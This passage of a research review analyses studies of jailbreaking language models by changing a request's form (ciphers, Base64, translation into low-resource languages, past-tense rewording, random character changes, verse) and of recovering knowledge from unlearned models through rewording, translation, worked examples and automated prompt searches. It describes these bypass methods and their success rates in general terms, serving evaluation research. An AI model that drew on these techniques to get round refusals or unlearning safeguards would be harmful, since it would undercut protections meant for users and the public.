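$$\text{success rate} = \text{share understood} \times \text{share answered among those understood}$$

GPT-4 gave unclear replies to 20 of the 32 requests in ROT13, answered five and refused seven. It could read most of the leetspeak and refused 84% of those requests. Its low rate of answering leetspeak requests is therefore evidence that its safeguards worked, while its low rate for ROT13 mostly reflects failed decoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 3% rate on Base64 is likewise not evidence that its safety training worked, because 91% of its replies were unclear.

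Wei and colleagues also used GPT-4 to generate a larger set of 317 requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. They kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused in plain form. They ran only their three most successful methods on this set, all of which combined several techniques, so the paper has no larger test of simple encoding.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried the same Base64 method on a later version of GPT-4, from June 2023, and the model answered only one of 520 requests. They suggested that OpenAI might have added safeguards against the method. The two studies used different requests, but that alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 34% to 0.2%.

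### One attempt and many attempts

Wei and colleagues also counted how many of the 32 requests each model answered under at least one of 28 methods. The result was 100% for all three models, although most of the individual methods worked on fewer than half of the requests. This is a different measure from the success rate of one transformation. For $k$ transformations of $N$ requests, it is

$$\text{any-attempt rate} = \frac{\text{number of requests } x_i \text{ with an answer to at least one of } T_1(x_i), \dots, T_k(x_i)}{N}.$$

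The any-attempt rate is at least as high as the rate of the best single transformation, and adding transformations can raise it but not lower it. If every attempt had an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$, or 64% for 20 attempts with $p$ at 5%. This formula usually overestimates the chance because real attempts are rarely independent. A request that a model refuses firmly in one form is likely to fail in others too.

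A developer who worries about persistent attackers needs the any-attempt rate. A researcher testing whether translation weakens refusals needs the rate for translation alone and a control in which the plain request gets the same number of attempts. The any-attempt rate overstates what users gain if they can't recognise a good answer. Somebody who asked for Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's year of birth in 20 ways might get several different years and have no way to choose between them.

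### Ciphers

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, reported higher rates for ciphers than Wei and colleagues did. They drew 199 requests from each of 11 categories of a Chinese safety test and translated them into English. In the crime category, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to none of the plain requests, but to 55% of those in Morse code, 73% in a Caesar cipher and 68% in ASCII codes, which represent each character as a number. GPT-4 also graded the answers, and human checkers agreed with its grades in this category about 96% of the time.

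But besides using a cipher, each of Yuan and colleagues' prompts gave the model a role and three examples of unsafe requests with unsafe answers. A control prompt with similar additions and no cipher scored 71%, about as high as the best cipher.

Another of their experiments separates the effects better by replacing the unsafe examples with harmless ones. The control then fell to 1% and ASCII to 2%, while the Caesar cipher still scored 26% and Morse code 40%. The Caesar cipher and Morse code therefore had an effect of their own on GPT-4, though a much smaller one than the main results suggest. Zhang and colleagues criticise the literature on encoded prompts for comparing plain requests with encoded requests inside a template, which attributes the template's effect to the encoding.

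Ciphers could work only on models able to read them. Human reviewers rated 94% of GPT-4's replies in the Caesar cipher as natural and relevant, but none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A new cipher that randomly rearranged the alphabet failed even with more than ten worked examples. But a model that can read a cipher can still respond safely in it. Claude 2 gave sensible replies to 96% of a small sample of requests in ASCII codes, and none were unsafe.

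Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, measured comprehension and compliance separately. Their cipher replaced selected words with agreed substitutes. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and labelled the results by hand. Single prompts succeeded 21% of the time on average, and 29% of the time when the model understood the question. These prompts also contained a sentence that steered the reply, so neither figure measures the effect of the cipher alone.

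Tests from 2026 on open-weight models mostly found that encoding requests had little effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested Base64, ROT13 and vowel removal on five such models. The average success rate was 1.3%, the highest was 9%, and ROT13 never worked. ROT13 may have failed because the models could not decode it. None of the models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13, and Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64 either.

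These two papers also illustrate how much a success rate depends on the set-up. For Base64 requests to Qwen2.5-14B, *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports a success rate of 1.5%. In the other paper, 21% of the same model's replies scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Different requests, different instructions around the encoded text or a lower threshold for harm could each produce this gap.

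*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tests five open-weight models on 2,100 prompts in seven families. Leetspeak and encodings cut harmful answers almost to zero, but the models also failed to understand far more of the prompts. Added emoji and invisible characters left most prompts understandable, and their effect on harmful answers varied by model. The near-zero rates for encodings are weak evidence about refusal training, because a more capable model that could read the same prompts might or might not refuse them.

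### Translation

In their main experiment, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of unsafe instructions, into 12 languages. They sent the translated requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. They then labelled the replies much as Wei and colleagues had.

GPT-4 answered 1% of the English requests. In four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), it answered between 16% (Guarani) and 53% (Zulu). In the eight better-resourced languages, the rates ranged from 0.6% for Italian to 13% for Bengali. Mismatched generalisation predicts this pattern, provided that the model can read the language.

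When harmful requests were translated into Hmong or Guarani, about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies were unclear. In many of these, it merely identified the language or translated the request. Yong and colleagues did not determine how many of the unclear replies were due to bad machine translation and how many to the model. They noticed that harmful answers to the translated prompts were less detailed than those produced by a role-play jailbreak in English.

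The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. If success in each language had been independent, the four separate rates would combine to 84%. The actual figure is close to that, so attempts in different languages failed on rather different requests, and a user who tried all four would succeed much more often than one who used only Zulu.

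*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* argues that safety on translated requests has improved since 2023. In its tests of five commercial models, translating requests into Chinese significantly increased the rate of unsafe answers only for GPT-4o-mini, from 7.6% to 13.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. But GPT-4 already answered only 2.7% of the requests in Chinese in the 2023 experiment, so the newer results cannot establish that the gap for low-resource languages has closed.

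*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compares refusals across 23 languages in three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models refused far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, while refusals of harmless requests stayed low. Their internal activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, so the relevant information was often present but did not lead to a refusal. All three models are small and date from 2024, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

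### Rewording in the past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, up to 20 times each. A harmless example of this change is turning "How do people make paper?" into "How did people make paper?" GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 57% after a single past-tense rewrite. Within 20 attempts, it answered 88%, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama-3 8B.

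The measured success rate varied considerably with the grader. GPT-4 as judge gave the 88%, while Llama-3 70B gave 65% for the same experiment and a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases gave 73%. The rule is especially unreliable. It counted 34% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to direct requests as successes, while GPT-4 counted 1%. All three graders still showed a large rise for GPT-4o.

Tense may not be the whole explanation. Requests in the future tense also worked on GPT-4o, which answered 61% of them within 20 attempts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that models treat questions about history as less harmful than questions about plans. Putting a request in the past tense also slightly changes its meaning. A general account of how people once did something is a fair answer, even if it would be little help to somebody who wanted to do the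 same thing now. Consistent with this, the method worked better on requests for general knowledge than on very specific ones.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out shortly afterwards. Within 20 attempts, o1-mini answered 84% of the requests and o1-preview answered 78%, as judged by GPT-4. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cautioned that many of these answers were too general to help an attacker much. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of the models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

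Extra training closed this gap. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and the model wrongly refused 6% of borderline but acceptable requests, up from 3%. At 5%, the attack stopped working, but wrong refusals rose to 22%. The result fits the view that the original safety data lacked such examples. The researchers tested only the past-tense form they had trained on, so the result does not show that the model learned to ignore wording in general.

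### Random character changes

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench and sent up to 10,000 different versions of each, randomly scrambling letters, switching capitals and altering characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. With the random changes, it answered 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000 attempts.

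Repetition alone does not explain the rise. In a control experiment, the researchers sent each unchanged request 500 times. With the same number of attempts, randomly changed requests had success rates 3.5 to 22 times as high as the control's on Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rate grew with the number of attempts $N$ roughly as

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model. As $N$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues said that the trend might mean the method would eventually work on any request, but they left larger numbers of attempts to future work.

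This is only partly evidence about how a request's form affects refusal. Resending successful prompts produced another harmful reply only about 30% of the time, and the researchers found no clear connection between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. So a particular scrambled spelling, unlike translation into Zulu, does not seem to reliably take a request outside what the model learned to refuse. Random changes make the replies more varied, and with enough attempts a rare harmful reply turns up.

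Grading becomes harder with so many attempts. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would, over 10,000 attempts at each request, flag about 63% of requests at least once. To catch such errors, Hughes and colleagues read every reply their automatic grader flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete. The tests from 2025 and 2026 that follow use at most five versions of a request, so they don't show how newer models would respond to thousands.

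### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested 25 models from nine companies in November 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, and the models gave unsafe replies to 62% of them on average. The paper gives no score for prose versions of these 20 requests, so it is unclear from that figure how much the verse contributed. Each model received only 20 poems, so one reply changes its score by five percentage points.

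In the larger experiment, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes safety tests, into verse. Each model received each request once as a poem and once in prose, as a control. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 8% for the prose versions to 43% for the poems, but the size of the rise varied greatly between companies.

| Company | Unsafe replies, prose → verse |
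|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% → 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% → 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% → 62.2% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% → 70.7% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% → 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% → 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% → 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% → 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% → 5.2% |

"Universal" in the title is too strong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose (0.6% compared with 2.3%), and GPT-5 nano's rate rose by less than one percentage point. The differences between companies are more informative than the average. Claude Opus 4.1 and other models that could certainly read English verse still refused almost all of the poems, so a capable model need not be sensitive to style. However, Bisconti and colleagues observed that the smaller GPT-5 models refused more poems than the largest, and suggested that small models may miss the meaning of a metaphor.

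Two features of the design may have raised the rates. First, the grading rules counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply gave no practical detail. Three open-weight models graded the replies by majority vote, and their grades agreed well with human labels on 600 replies, but the people followed the same rules. Second, the researchers checked only that each poem stayed in the same category of harm, not that it still asked for the same thing. All the poems in the larger experiment came from one model with one set of instructions, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to verse in general.

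### Several forms of the same request

*Single Canonical Prompts* allows a direct comparison between one form of a request and several. Each of its 370 harmful requests appears in plain English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of English and Chinese, and as an indirect question. The table gives the share of requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Plain English | Worst single form | At least one of five forms |
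|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

No rewritten form was worse than plain English for every model. Six of the 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the plain request were statistically significant, and most of those were decreases. For the two Gemini models, plain English was the worst form or tied for worst. Someone who tested only translation, or only paraphrase, would have concluded that the transformation hardly mattered.

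Yet the form that drew an unsafe reply varied from request to request. Between 5% and 13% of all requests got a safe reply in plain English and an unsafe one in at least one other form. To check whether this was random variation, the researchers sent the plain version five times to two of the models, set to give their most likely reply. None of the 370 requests changed from a safe reply to an unsafe one. The effect is therefore real, though small compared with the increases reported in 2023 and 2024.

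Unfaithful rewrites may explain part of the difference from earlier work. Claude, which also graded the answers for safety, judged that only 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent, compared with 92–94% for the other forms. An indirect question that has lost its harmful purpose will get a safe answer, which makes the form look less dangerous than it is. Excluding the unfaithful rewrites changed the any-form results little; Gemini 2.5 Pro's result fell from 27.8% to 25.9%.

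Rewriting also caused refusals of harmless requests. When the form of 250 acceptable prompts changed, the models refused between 6% and 18% of them that they had answered in the original form. The harmless prompts covered different subjects from the harmful ones, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. Both are consistent with models being generally unstable in how they respond to wording, which could lead to unsafe answers as well as refusals of harmless requests.

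### What these designs cannot show

The experiments overlap because several use requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Yong and colleagues took all their requests from it, and Gibbs and colleagues took the goals they disguised. The past-tense study and *Single Canonical Prompts* took some of their requests from it. If a developer has trained a model on AdvBench, the model may refuse the plain versions unusually well, which would make the gap between plain and rewritten versions larger than it would be for new requests. A few hundred requests that researchers chose for convenience also cannot represent everything people might ask.

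Because companies change commercial models without publishing what they changed, Wei and colleagues collected their data for each model within six days. When a later version resists a method, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company retrained the model, added a filter or trained on the published examples. The newest commercial models in these tests date from 2025, so their results should not be assumed to apply to the models available in late 2026.

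Researchers who invent a jailbreak have little reason to write it up unless it works. The low success rates for Base64 and ROT13 in 2026 appear in appendices to papers about other subjects, where the encodings served as a check on a different method. An unknown number of failed transformations were probably never published, so an average of published success rates would be too high.

Most of these studies also graded whether the model engaged with a request, not whether its answer was correct. If Al-Kuwaiti's year of birth were a forbidden subject, replies of 1948 and 1956 would both count as successful jailbreaks, even though they can't both be correct. Wei and colleagues had the impression that the answers they obtained were often accurate, but they did not measure this. The success rates therefore show that refusals can fail when the form of a request changes, but they don't measure how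 much usable knowledge the model then provides.

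## Experiments on unlearned models with reworded, translated and reformatted questions

Most tests of unlearning use questions with known answers, so they can measure whether a model gives correct information when the form of a question changes. Studies of refusals usually don't measure this. In experiments from 2024 to 2026, such changes recovered a lot of knowledge after some unlearning methods and almost none after others. Some of the largest reported gains came from models that had stopped giving valid answers and then started again, which is different from recovering lost knowledge.

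### Two unlearning methods and about 40 test prompts

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland compared RMU with LLMU, an older method that reverses the usual training signal to make the target text less probable. A second term in LLMU's loss keeps the model's outputs on other text close to those of the original model. The researchers applied both methods to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They tried to remove general biology knowledge in one set of experiments, using Wikipedia articles as the forget set, and the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP in another.

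Doshi and Stickland then changed the form of the test questions. Some prompts put five answered questions from an unrelated subject, such as law or physics, before the real one. Others translated the question, turned it into a poem or a conversation, replaced its technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front of it. They list 17 subjects for the answered questions, 14 kinds of rewording and 11 languages, which makes about 40 prompts. For each unlearned model, they report the prompt that gave the highest accuracy. The best of 40 results will usually be a little too high, because some prompts do well by luck.

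Li and colleagues always took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, whereas Doshi and Stickland looked at what the model produced and marked anything other than a letter as wrong. Under Doshi and Stickland's rule, a model that picks letters at random still scores about 25%, but a model that mostly produces gibberish can score close to zero.

They also chose which version of each unlearned model to test. Except for one RMU model that Li and colleagues had published, they looked for versions that scored below 20% on the forbidden subject and kept reasonable general ability. A model that knew nothing about the subject and guessed would score about 25%, so this rule favoured versions that often failed to answer.

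### The 1,750% increase

The paper's introduction reports that simple prompts raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. This figure comes from translating WMDP's cybersecurity questions into Farsi for Llama-3-8B unlearned with LLMU. Accuracy rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing and far below the original model's 46.6%. The percentage increase is huge because the unlearned model hardly ever answered the untranslated questions with a letter, so its starting score was almost zero.

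A more useful approach is to split accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{accuracy when answered}$$

Accuracy when answered is the share of correct answers among questions where the model gives a valid choice. Doshi and Stickland report both this and overall accuracy, so dividing overall accuracy by accuracy when answered gives the share of questions answered.

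On the WMDP biology questions, the most effective prompt for Llama-3-8B with LLMU was a translation into Hindi. Accuracy rose from 3.0% to 37.4%, while accuracy when answered fell from 59.4% to 48.6%. The shares answered were therefore

$$\frac{0.030}{0.594} \approx 5\% \quad \text{before translation, and} \quad \frac{0.374}{0.486} \approx 77\% \quad \text{after it.}$$

Translation mainly got the model to answer again. It made the model about 15 times as likely to give a valid letter, but those letters were somewhat less likely to be right.

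The same calculation works for the other WMDP results in which a prompt raised accuracy. Each cell gives the figure for the original question and then for the most effective prompt.

| Subject, model and method | Accuracy | Accuracy when answered | Share answered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5% → 22.0% | 68.9% → 60.5% | 27% → 36% |
| Biology, Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6% → 27.4% | 39.1% → 35.0% | 37% → 78% |
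| Biology, Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 5% → 77% |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B, RMU | 10.6% → 24.1% | 39.8% → 37.3% | 27% → 65% |
| Cybersecurity, Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 1.0% → 17.8% | 51.4% → 46.8% | 2% → 38% |

In all five cases, the model answered more questions but got a smaller share of them right. When the researchers had instead tried to remove biology in general, five worked examples from an unrelated subject raised both the number of questions answered and the share of those answered correctly in three of the four models. For Llama-3-8B with LLMU, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 57.2% to 64.3%, so in that case the prompt did more than get the model to answer again.

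Accuracy when answered should be compared carefully across conditions because the model may answer different questions in each. In the Hindi case, the 59.4% figure is based on only 5% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, or about 64. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 71%, so the fall to 48.6% could be chance. Those 64 questions may also have been unusually easy, or the least similar to the forget set.

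One way to score all the questions alike is to credit each unanswered one with the 25% that a guess would earn. The biology score for Llama-3-8B with LLMU then rises from 27% to 43%, compared with 71% for the original model. The cybersecurity score behind the 1,750% figure rises from 26% to 33%. These recoveries show that LLMU left some of the knowledge in the model, but they are much smaller than the headline figure suggests. They may also be underestimates, because some of the remaining gap could come from translation errors or from the model's weaker Hindi and Farsi. The paper doesn't report the original Llama's score on the translated questions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

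Llama-3-8B with RMU resisted every prompt on WMDP. On the questions it answered, its accuracy was 29.6% in biology and 33.6% in cybersecurity, and no prompt raised either figure to 35%. Doshi and Stickland treated answers below that level as too close to guessing to be useful. They listed the prompts' failure on this model among the limitations of their tests. The model had also lost some general ability. Further training on ordinary web text restored its original WMDP scores, so its resistance to about 40 prompts did not mean that the knowledge was gone.

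### Eight methods and three model families

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) ran many of the same prompts on a wider range of models, covering eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They used WMDP's biology questions and scored each one both by the model's output and by the most probable of the four answer letters, to check whether a model that failed to answer still gave the right option the highest probability.

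Zephyr-7B with RMU gave a valid letter for 37% of the questions and got 39% of those right. For the rest, its most probable letter was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing, so the model had no hidden preference for the correct letter on those questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered therefore overstated its overall ability, because those were the minority on which RMU had worked least well. Jang and colleagues concluded that many earlier reports of recovered knowledge are better explained by the format of the answers.

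The clear exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), a method that trains a model to write about the target subject as a novice would. ELM reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%. Accuracy rose to 57.3% when the researchers put irrelevant Hindi text before the English question. The ELM model had already answered about 90% of the unmodified questions, so answering more questions cannot account for this rise.

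Something about the irrelevant text must have interfered with the suppression, but it isn't clear what. Irrelevant English and Latin text raised accuracy to only 39%, and translating the question itself into Hindi left it at about 28%. The three passages differed in content as well as language, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language. Jang and colleagues suggested that how the text splits into tokens might be responsible, and left the question to later work. The effect recurred in all five ELM models they tested, across all three families. With the most probable letter taken as the answer, scores rose from 29–34% to 47–59%.

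The next table compares the eight methods on one base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again taking the most probable letter as the answer. The third column gives the best result from ten prompts that reworded or translated the question or added text. The last column measures general ability by the score on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU.

| Unlearning method | Original question | Best of ten prompts | tinyMMLU |
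|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58% |
| PullBack & proJect | 32.3% | 35.2% | 61% |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4% | 32.7% | 59% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 53% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 31.7% | 50% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 27.1% | 31.0% | 50% |
| Gradient Difference | 27.4% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Representation Noising | 25.3% | 26.8% | 37% |

All the gains except ELM's are below four percentage points. Most of them could be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points with 1,273 questions, and the third column again shows the best of several results.

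Jang and colleagues judged that the last four methods in the table had lost general ability and that this might partly explain their robustness. Representation Noising is the clearest example, since a model that scores 37% on general questions has little knowledge of any kind to recover. tinyMMLU has only 100 questions, so the smaller differences in scores are uncertain. PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting give better evidence of robust unlearning because they kept their general ability, but that evidence covers only prompts that were not adapted to these methods.

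### Worked examples and automated conversations

Diamant and colleagues tried to recover unlearned biology knowledge with worked examples from the same field. On Zephyr-7B with ELM, accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 26.6% to 55.8% with examples from MMLU's school and college biology questions, to 47.1% with safe, expert-level examples close to the forbidden topics, and to 39.7% with examples from WMDP itself. Examples closer to the forbidden subject helped less, perhaps because they looked more like the text on which ELM had trained the model to act as a novice. Jang and colleagues had used WMDP questions as examples and found no useful recovery.

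After the other four methods, worked examples left the models near 25% on WMDP, but the same examples also ruined their performance on safe biology questions. Zephyr-7B with RMU fell from 47% to about 25% on the safe questions, and with simNPO it fell from 67% to 25%, while the original model scored 99%. Llama-3-8B scored exactly 25% on the safe questions after each of the four methods, with both sets of examples, as expected from a model that gives the same letter every time. A chance-level score on WMDP under these conditions is little evidence of whether the hazardous knowledge is still there, because the model has stopped answering biology questions sensibly.

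Diamant and colleagues also used two automated black-box attacks, which rely only on a model's inputs and outputs. In each, one model converses with another and keeps revising its approach. On Llama-3-8B, no unlearning method's biology score exceeded 26% under either attack. GCG, which uses the model's internals, was far more successful. After unlearning with OrthoGrad, a method that adjusts its updates to avoid disturbing the retain set, GCG raised accuracy from 27.4% to 62.5%, while accuracy was 24.7% under both conversational attacks. That model still held nearly all of the knowledge, which the black-box attacks did not reveal.

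The ordering isn't fixed, though. On Zephyr-7B with ELM, one of the conversational attacks reached 54.1% and GCG reached 49.3%.

### Form-dependence

Form-dependence is the tendency of unlearning to work on the phrasing or format used in training but fail on others. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces a test called ORT to measure it. The test asks about 200 famous people in four formats: a direct question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a direct question that tells the model to write its answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the character-by-character questions cover the same facts as the direct ones, so any difference in results within either pair comes from the format.

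Ye and colleagues applied four unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and measured the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Two of the methods train on questions and answers. Rejection tuning teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know, and DPO teaches it to prefer such a reply to its original answer. The other two, gradient ascent and NPO, train on ordinary prose about the person and make that prose less probable. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage of its original value.

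| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection tuning | 58% | 34% | 6% | 19% |
| DPO | 49% | 27% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 49% | 20% | 15% |
| NPO | 47% | 53% | 20% | 17% |

Rejection tuning and DPO worked best on direct questions, which look most like their training data, and barely worked on multiple choice, which looks least like it. Ye and colleagues called this "cross-task transfer failure". The model learns to decline questions in a certain format, and a different format doesn't trigger the refusal.

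The other two methods worked about equally well on direct questions and blanks but did much worse on the other formats, because those formats require the model to produce different tokens. Training on a biography of King makes "1947" less probable in text about him. In a multiple-choice question where 1947 is option A, the model only has to produce the letter A, which the training did not make less probable. Writing an answer character by character has a similar effect, because "B", "a" and "c" are different tokens from those that normally spell King's pseudonym, Bachman. The researchers called this "unseen token generalization failure". The failure suggests that the methods had weakened links between particular tokens instead of removing the fact.

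A multiple-choice score cannot fall as far as the others, because even a model with no knowledge of the answer would give the correct letter a probability of about 25%. This limit explains very little of the result. Complete loss of knowledge would have lowered the probability from 71% to about 25%, a relative fall of about 65%, whereas rejection tuning produced a fall of 6%.

The 58% figure needs a larger correction because rejection tuning also cut the probability of correct answers about people it was supposed to leave alone, by 48% on direct questions, 29% on blanks and 5% on multiple choice. Most of its apparent success therefore came from declining direct questions in general, whoever they were about. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", describes such methods as closer to alignment because they mainly change when a model abstains.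 On that view, the poor results for rejection tuning and DPO are further evidence about refusal training, and the results for gradient ascent and NPO are better evidence about unlearning.

The pattern was less regular on a second model, Mistral-7B. Rejection tuning reduced the probability on multiple choice by 11%, more than gradient ascent did (3%), and slightly raised it on character-by-character answers. Gradient ascent reduced the probability on character-by-character answers by 55%, but much of this was general damage, since it also caused a 42% reduction for people outside the forget set. The formats on which a method fails can differ between models, but on both models every method did far worse on some formats than on others.

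### A model that forgot Harry Potter's style but not the facts

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, an early test of unlearning, Lynch, Guo and colleagues had already found a large difference between formats. They examined "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B that two other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Those researchers had replaced terms specific to the books with generic ones and fine-tuned the model on the altered text. When the model continued passages about the books, GPT-4 scored how familiar it seemed with them. The familiarity score was 77% lower than for the original Llama-2.

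The unlearned model still showed less familiarity than the original when prompted in Spanish and Russian, but the original did badly in these languages, which left little room for a difference. Two jailbreak prompts raised familiarity modestly. Including the opening lines of the first book or a short summary in the prompt had a similar effect, although a model could raise its score partly by reusing names from the passage.

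The forgetting almost disappeared when the researchers asked trivia questions. The unlearned model did nearly as well as the original on questions with two options, and slightly better than the original on short-answer questions. Lynch and colleagues suggested that the familiarity measure had made the method look more effective than it was. To score high on that measure, a model must produce text full of terms from the books, which the training taught it to avoid. Trivia questions test facts in a form that the training didn't cover, as multiple-choice questions do in ORT.

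### Translation and paraphrase of invented facts

*OFMU* (2025) tests models that have unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors. It uses paraphrased questions, questions in a second language that ask for an English answer, and questions that take two or three steps to reach the fact. NPO and SimNPO did worse on the last two kinds. RMU caused less forgetting than the other methods but preserved more general ability, while gradient ascent caused more forgetting but also severe damage. *OFMU* also introduces its own method, which was the most consistent, so its comparison is not neutral.

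*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports a more favourable result for unlearning. Rewording questions about forgotten facts changed the amount of knowledge the models revealed by between −3.7 and +1.6 percentage points. Most of the changes between languages were decreases, so rewording rarely brought a fact back. Recovery was also harder when the answer had to be in a different language from the question, with one measure of overlap with the correct answer falling from an average of 0.066 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of producing an answer across languages, so a low score in such a test should not count as successful forgetting.

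This is evidence against a simple view of form-dependence in which any new wording undoes unlearning. But an average can stay the same while individual facts become easier or harder to elicit. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which introduces a benchmark in 174 languages, gives an example of two wordings of the same question producing different results. After unlearning, a model gave the correct name of an invented author born in Baku a likelihood of 0.827 when the prompt began "Tell me", and 0.621 when the prompt was phrased as a question with the details in another order. Both figures are high, so unlearning had largely failed on this fact with either wording. The example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

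### Automated searches for a working prompt

All the tests so far, apart from Diamant and colleagues' attacks, used prompts that people had fixed in advance. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search instead. One language model proposes changes to a question, the unlearned model responds, and a score for how much of the hidden answer the response reveals guides the next round. The search is black-box, but it is much more demanding than translation or rewording. It can try up to 4,220 prompts per question, and its prompts can include role-play and other additions that go beyond a change of form.

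On 400 questions about TOFU authors, the original wording recovered between 0% and 5% of the answers, depending on the unlearning method. The search recovered 60% after SimNPO, 36% after NPO, 17% after RMU and 8% after Gradient Difference. Sending one attack prompt to the SimNPO model 1,000 times without revising it recovered 45%, so some of the search's success came from repetition alone. Revisions mattered more after the methods that teach a model to reply "I don't know", where repetition recovered at most 5% and the search recovered 22%.

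On 100 WMDP biology questions, the success rate was 93% after one of these "I don't know" methods, 60% after NPO and 31% after Gradient Difference. The 93% is the paper's best-known result, but it is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks. A model that knew nothing and picked a fresh random letter each time would give the correct one at least once in 17 attempts with a probability of

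$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{17} \approx 99\%.$$

The models' choices were not that random, since the Gradient Difference model had got only 24% of the questions right after 1,000 repeated attempts. But the search also used the correct letter to score prompts, favoring those that made it more probable. Such a prompt might work by helping the model retrieve a fact or simply by biasing it towards a letter. A useful control would be to run the same search on a model that never learned the answers, or to use a wrong letter as the target. The published comparisons include only unlearned models.

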